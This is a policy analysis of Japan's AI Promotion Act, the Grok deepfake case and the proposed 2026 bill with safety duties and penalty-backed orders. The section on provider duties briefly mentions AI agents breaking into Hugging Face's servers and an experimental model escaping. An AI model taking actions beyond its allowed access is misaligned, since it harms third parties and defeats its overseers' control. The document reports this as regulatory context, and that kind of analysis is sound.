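In January 2026, four months after the AI Promotion Act took full effect, users of the social network X were using its built-in chatbot, Grok, to turn photographs of real people, including children, into sexualised images. The victims lived in many countries, so several governments faced the problem at once, with very different powers to respond. Japan's government could do little more than ask X questions. When officials reviewed the Act that autumn, they reported that some firms had not cooperated with their inquiries, and by the end of November they had outlined a bill with duties, orders and penalties.

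### The Grok case

| January 2026 | Authority | What it did | What it could do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator | Sent X urgent questions | Open a formal investigation |
| 10 | Indonesia | Blocked Grok | Keep the block in place |
| 12 | Ofcom | Opened a formal investigation | Fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue |
| 14 and 16 | California's attorney general | Opened an investigation, then ordered Grok's developer, xAI, to stop | Sue |
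| 16 | Japan | Announced that it had asked X for improvements and sent written questions, which X had not yet answered | Give guidance and advice |
| 26 | European Commission | Opened an inquiry under the Digital Services Act | Fine X up to 6% of its worldwide turnover |

Britain and Japan both began by questioning X, but X had much more reason to answer Britain. Within a week, Ofcom opened a formal investigation under a law that lets it impose large fines. If X had ignored Japan's questions, officials could have offered it advice under Article 16 and perhaps named it publicly. Naming X would have achieved very little because it was already widely known which company had made the chatbot.

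Japanese law covered the people who made the images, as earlier deepfake cases had shown. But prosecutors pursue offenders one at a time, while X and xAI could change what Grok would produce for everyone.

The Commission acted last, but its inquiry went beyond particular images. Takashi Nakazaki (2026), in *ヨーロッパ・オセアニアの最新法制度動向* ("Recent Legal Developments in Europe and Oceania"), says it concerned the systemic risks of introducing Grok's features on X. The Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce such risks, so the Commission could also ask how X had prepared for them.

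On 9 January, X limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to put them in revealing clothing. Indonesia conditionally restored access to Grok on 1 February.

The changes are hard to credit to any one regulator. Ofcom had asked first, Indonesia's block came between the two changes, and California opened its investigation on the day of the second. Politicians, journalists and X's own users were criticising the company throughout. X also made its main changes for everyone at once, so there is no unaffected country for comparison.

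Japan's request is among the less likely causes because the government announced it after both changes, although officials may have approached X earlier in private. X said it would stop people from generating some kinds of images only in places where those images were illegal, which suggests that statutes mattered.

### The record of Article 16

The government has published little about how it has used Article 16, which lets it collect information and analyse cases but not compel answers. In an outline dated 18 November 2026, a Cabinet Office working group wrote that the government had carried out inquiries under the article and that some firms had not cooperated, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る* (2026) ("Outline for AI Act Review Limits Penalties to Defying Reports or Orders"). The group did not identify the firms or the inquiries.

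X had not replied by 16 January but may have done so later, so it may not be one of these firms. The number of refusals is also unknown. Article 16 was barely working if three out of four firms refused, but it worked for most purposes if only three out of a hundred did, though those three might have had the most information to conceal.

The working group's members raised more specific problems at their first meeting, on 28 October, though the minutes do not attribute comments to individuals. One member thought voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not others, and that the time might have come to require some disclosures by law, as Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討* (2026) ("AI Act Review Considers Safety Duties and Orders Backed by Penalties for High-Performance AI") reports. Another raised the gap in Article 16 concerning harm that was likely but had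 not yet happened. Members also noted that laws for particular industries mostly govern how people use AI, so nothing covers the stage when firms develop and experiment with models.

The government had considered a stronger version of the Act. In January 2025, Jiji Press' *Japan to Disclose Names of Malicious AI Biz* reported that the government was considering requiring AI operators to cooperate by providing information, and that investigations would extend to cases that could lead to cyberattacks or fraud. The Act that passed four months later contains only a general duty to cooperate. Officials had therefore seen the need for information before the Act passed, and chose to see whether firms would provide it without a specific obligation.

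### Reaching foreign firms

The Study Group had expected a light law to work partly because Japanese companies have a reputation for taking compliance seriously. The evidence since then does not directly test that premise, because the uncooperative firms might be Japanese, but it gives little support for expecting the same of foreign companies. X had not answered by the time Japan announced its questions, and Google declined two of the three principles in the intellectual property code.

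Foreign firms do engage with the Japanese government. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI sent representatives to the working group's hearing in November, and Anthropic asked for binding rules. These companies want Japanese customers and have staff in the country, so they have commercial reasons to stay on good terms with the government. Those reasons are strongest when an inquiry is easy to answer and weaker when an honest answer would reveal a trade secret, help a plaintiff in California or delay a product worldwide.

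A penalty would change that calculation only if Japan could enforce it. Members of the working group warned that if it could not, the burden would fall mainly on domestic firms. IT Home's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施* (2026) ("Japan Considers Penalties for Frontier AI That Gets Out of Control") cites a Kyodo News report of 11 November that how to protect Japanese users would become a pressing question if the rules covered American model developers. A local subsidiary gives officials somewhere to deliver an order and perhaps assets to seize. If a company serves Japanese users entirely from abroad, officials may have neither, and could then only seek help from another government or block the service, as Indonesia did.

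### How the review began

Officials attributed the revision mainly to new dangers. In June 2026, about six months after adopting its first AI Basic Plan, the government released a draft revision. Japan Herald's *Japan to enhance global cooperation on AI risks* reported that the draft highlighted the growing risk of AI-enabled cyberattacks, with Anthropic's Claude Mythos model in mind. According to One Asia Lawyers, the cabinet approved the revised plan on 14 July, including its promise to keep the AI Act under review.

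The government still wanted to promote AI. On 26 October, its expert panel on AI strategy discussed what public services and industry should look like by 2030, including a system that gives people the support they need without their having to apply. Only 8.9% of organisations in health and social care and 12.4% in logistics and transport had adopted generative AI, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *政府のAI戦略専門調査会、2030年の「AX」像の試案を提示* (2026) ("Government's AI Strategy Panel Presents Draft Vision for 2030"). At the same meeting, the panel heard plans for the working group on the AI Act.

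George Shishido, a law professor at the University of Tokyo, chairs the seven-member group. Two other members, the lawyers Keiji Tonomura and Atsushi Okada, had worked on the 2024 draft on whether Japan needed legal rules for the most capable models. The group also includes ABEJA's chief executive and a representative of Keidanren, the main business federation, but nobody from a consumer organisation.

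Akihisa Shiozaki, a state minister at the Cabinet Office, opened the first meeting by saying that the choice was no longer simply between more regulation and less. Several members worried about regulating too much. They wanted to leave out problems that data-protection law or industry rules could handle, and feared that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the law applied to them. Others brought up emergency orders, immediate penalties where public safety was at stake, and publicly downloadable models with no identifiable developer.

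### From four items to a bill

At the second meeting, on 11 November, officials proposed a way to keep the new law narrow. They divided AI into systems above and below a certain level of performance, and risks into specified risks and all others. Only specified risks from high-performance AI would need hard law. Existing statutes and guidelines would cover the other three combinations.

The officials also distinguished firms that provide AI services from the people and businesses that use them. Criminal law and industry rules already cover much of what users do, as they did with the deepfakes, but no existing law required providers to keep their models safe. They therefore prioritized providers and listed four provisions to put into law: a duty to take safety measures, mandatory reports to the government, a government power to issue recommendations, and a government power to issue orders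 backed by penalties.

A week later the working group circulated its outline without meeting in person. The outline split reporting into a duty to report serious harm and a duty to answer government demands for information. It also gave Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) a larger role.

On 27 November, only 30 days after the working group first met, the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill. Jiji Press' *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties* (2026) reports that the government wants to finish the bill early and submit it to the Diet, and that its drafters apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind.

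| | AI Promotion Act, 2025 | Proposals of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Firms covered | Any business that develops, provides or uses AI | Providers of high-performance AI with enough use in Japan |
| Safety measures | No specific duty | Duty to guard against specified risks |
| Information | General duty to cooperate | Duties to report serious harm and answer official demands |
| When officials can act | Case analysis after an infringement of rights | When serious harm has occurred or may occur |
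| If a firm refuses | Guidance and advice | Penalties for defying an order or failing to report |

### Which AI and which risks

The specified risks are the use of AI for cyberattacks or for terrorism with chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons, and unexpected AI behaviour that seriously disrupts society. The working group considered it inappropriate to regulate every AI risk through one law. It also rejected regulating AI development and use as such, and saw no need to change the national policy of promoting both.

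A service would fall under the law only if its AI could play a central role in causing such harm. The group considered exempting services that pose little risk by design, such as those built for a single purpose. It has not set a performance threshold. The EU and California use thresholds based on computing power. One member argued that dangerous models will take less computing power to build over time, so officials should also measure what models can do.

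The service must also have a certain amount of use in Japan. The group wrote that foreign providers should "naturally" be covered if their services meet this condition. It reasoned that a Japanese law should deal with harm in Japan and that a firm with many users there can be expected to know it has duties.

That reasoning works better for some dangers than for others. If a popular chatbot starts to behave unpredictably, its number of Japanese users is a fair guide to how much harm it could do in Japan. But a criminal abroad can attack a Japanese hospital with a model that almost nobody in Japan uses. The hospital would suffer just as much as if the model were popular there, but the provider might fall outside the law.

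The outline may also not cover developers that only publish their models for anyone to download. It regulates firms that provide information-processing services with AI, and publishing a model may not count as providing such a service. The group could still write a definition that includes these developers.

The tutoring company would probably have no new duties. The working group thought the firm that supplies the underlying model should take the safety measures, and was wary of imposing the same duties on businesses that only build such a model into their products. This is sensible if the developer's safeguards still work in those products. But if the tutoring company's extra training weakened the model's refusal to write malware, the developer might never find out. The group left room to treat such cases differently, since it objected only to putting the same duties on every downstream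 firm.

### What firms would have to do

Providers would have to make their AI refuse dangerous questions, such as how to carry out a cyberattack or make biological weapons. They would also have to stop it from unexpectedly breaking into other companies' servers. IT Home's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026) ("Japan Plans to Amend Its AI Law") summarises a late-November Kyodo report that gives both examples.

The second duty closely fits what OpenAI's agents did to Hugging Face. But those models were still in testing, and the working group's officials had not decided how to regulate the research, development and service stages. If the duty began only when a firm offered a model to customers, Japan's rules would have the same gap as the EU's research exemption, which OpenAI and Anthropic might exploit. A provider could comply fully with the rules for its public chatbot while a more powerful experimental model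 escaped.

The reporting duties have a similar limit. The outline's wording requires a provider to report when serious harm has occurred, so a near miss would not clearly qualify. The government could demand information about a near miss, because the group wanted it to act where serious harm was possible, but it would usually have to hear about the incident first from someone other than the provider.

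Even so, the power to demand answers would fix the most obvious fault in Article 16. Officials could ask about a likely attack without waiting for a victim, and a firm could not end the matter by ignoring them.

Officials would also need the expertise to judge a firm's answers. The working group wants to expand AISI's role, although the outline does not specify how. Without more testing capacity, the ministry could compel a firm to send a technical report and still have to rely on the firm's explanation of it.

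### Orders before penalties

The working group preferred indirect penalties to punishing firms directly for what they do, or fail to do, in developing and using AI. According to Kyodo, officials who find a provider's safeguards inadequate first recommend improvements, then order them if the provider ignores the recommendation, and impose a penalty only if it still refuses.

Issuing an order before a fine has a practical advantage. Nobody can write a rule today that specifies exactly which safeguards will be adequate for next year's models, and it would be unfair to fine a company for misreading a vague rule. With an order, the regulator can state what a particular firm must fix. This sequence also fits responsive regulation.

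The disadvantage is that a firm may gain by waiting. Suppose proper safeguards cost 10 million yen a month, and officials take eight months to notice that they are missing, recommend them and then order them. A firm that installs them only after the order saves 80 million yen compared with a firm that acted responsibly from the beginning, and it pays no penalty even if criminals used its model in the meantime.

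Customers and courts could reduce that advantage. In a negligence case, a victim could argue that the provider had breached a statutory duty, which ought to carry more weight than ignoring a guideline. But many victims of a cyberattack will never learn which model the attackers used.

Failure to report may be an exception to the gradual approach. The outline's list includes penalties for breaching the reporting duty. If these cover concealing a serious incident, the state could punish a firm for doing so without first sending a demand or an order. This would make sense, since officials cannot demand a report on an incident they do not know about.

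The outline does not set out a separate emergency power, although members had raised the idea. A recommendation followed by an order can work for a chatbot that answers questions about explosives it should refuse, but it would be too slow for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, unless the bill lets officials go straight to an order.

The size of the penalties is also uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026) reports a maximum fine of 100 million yen (about $628,000) for businesses and up to a year in prison for individuals. It also lists on-site inspections, penalties for false reports and the public naming of firms that ignore a recommendation or order. The figures are unconfirmed, since neither the Jiji report nor the summary of Kyodo's report contains them. A fine of that size would be lower than California's maximum for a single violation and far below the EU's. The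 threat of prison for a manager in Tokyo would probably matter more to a large developer than the fine.

### What the companies wanted

On 11 November, the working group heard from six companies: the Japanese firms NTT, Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, as well as Google and the Japanese arms of Anthropic and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office published four of their submissions but withheld those of Sakana AI and OpenAI Japan. Outsiders therefore cannot compare what OpenAI asked for in Tokyo with its public call for California to strengthen SB 53.

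Anthropic Japan went furthest, calling voluntary efforts by developers insufficient and supporting clear rules, with government oversight, for those building the most advanced models. It wanted the law to require reports of serious incidents and a risk report every six months. In return, it asked that one model evaluation and one report meet several countries' requirements, and that firms' reports under the G7's Hiroshima process count towards any duty under Japanese law.

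Anthropic already produces risk reports, so it would find a law requiring them easier to follow than rivals that don't. That is a reason to check whether its proposal favors Anthropic, but it doesn't make the proposal wrong. The working group's five-item outline does not include regular risk reports, so at least one leading developer has asked for more regulation than the government has so far proposed.

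Google wanted lighter regulation and warned against a rigid approach and against duties that firms would have to meet before offering a model. It said that if Japan required incident reports, they should fit existing rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents and cover only cases such as those that had actually caused serious damage in Japan. Google also wanted safety standards to apply to every business regardless of size, home country or whether it lets people download its models.

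Google's last request is reasonable, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when a small company makes it. The request would also put duties on competitors whose open models are free. Limiting reports to actual damage in Japan is harder to justify, because a failure that injured people in Korea could happen in Japan the next day, and Japanese officials would learn of the Korean case only from the press or by asking.

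SB Intuitions, the SoftBank subsidiary, argued that the law would be unfair to domestic firms if it did not cover services that foreign companies run from servers abroad, because the burden would then fall on firms that took precautions in Japan. It also wanted the government to ask only for information it needed and to avoid excessive demands for trade secrets. SB Intuitions had agreed to answer questions under the intellectual property code, while Google, a larger competitor, declined.

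The outline adopted many of these ideas. It called for consistency with foreign rules, care with trade secrets, clear criteria, and no duplicate paperwork, and it covered foreign services. Nihon Jiji Shimbun noted the overlap with the companies' proposals. Members had raised clarity and foreign enforcement two weeks before the hearing, so the overlap isn't good evidence that the companies dictated the result. But every outside witness was an AI or telecoms company, and a hospital or a victim of a cyberattack might have asked for something different, such as a duty to warn the people affected.

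### What stays under guidance

Most of Japan's original approach would survive. Existing laws and voluntary guidance would still cover biased hiring systems, leaks of personal data, bad advice from chatbots and the transparency of ordinary AI products. The intellectual property code would also remain. The March 2027 version of the ministries' business guidelines will cover robots as well as AI agents, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun.

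A separate working group is revising the government's classification of AI risks. After three meetings it was moving towards a draft, and officials had kept their papers for every meeting private. That makes it difficult for outsiders to see why a risk is put in a particular category, which will matter more if the category determines whether a firm faces a legal duty.

The Grok images would probably also be covered only by guidance. They did not involve a cyberattack or a weapon, and they do not fit easily under unexpected behaviour because Grok was doing what its users asked. If the same thing happened after the bill passed, Japan might still only be able to ask X to answer questions voluntarily. The drafters could avoid this by giving the government a general power to demand answers from large AI providers, with penalties for refusal, while keeping the safety duties narrow. This would add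 little work for most firms because they would only have to respond when asked.

### Failure or successful review

One interpretation is that the approach failed. The government relied on firms to tell it what it needed to know, and when some refused, it had no way to make them answer. The critics who had asked for penalties in the 2025 consultation can fairly say they predicted this.

The other is that the approach worked as its designers intended. They began with a light law that required a review as circumstances changed, and they acted on that requirement. The working group first met less than 14 months after the Act took full effect, whereas under the three-year cycle that Japan uses for its data-protection law, the review might not have begun until 2028. The new proposals also target the parts of the law that officials found inadequate and leave alone firms that pose little risk. A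 detailed law passed in early 2025 might have set a computing threshold that the government would now have to replace.

Article 16 failed, but it goes too far to say that Japan's whole approach did. Refusals show that a duty to cooperate without consequences was not enough to get information from every firm. They are little evidence of whether guidelines improve contracts or whether ordinary firms take sensible precautions. Nobody has shown that Japan suffered more harm from AI than countries with stricter laws, and the Grok case cannot show it either, because X's main changes also reached Japanese users.

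The second interpretation overstates the review clause's role. A legislature can amend a law whether or not the law calls for it, as Californian legislators are trying to do with SB 53. The clause sets no date, so the Japanese government could have waited. It seems to have acted because models that could help with serious cyberattacks had arrived and laws abroad were stricter. The clause probably made it easier for ministers to present the change as part of the original plan.

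By starting lightly, Japan also lost time that the review cannot recover. For more than a year, officials lacked answers that a simple duty to provide information might have given them. The government had considered such a duty before the Act passed, and could have imposed it without approving products or setting technical standards. The duty was the easiest part of the law to get right at the start, and the Diet has yet to pass the correction.
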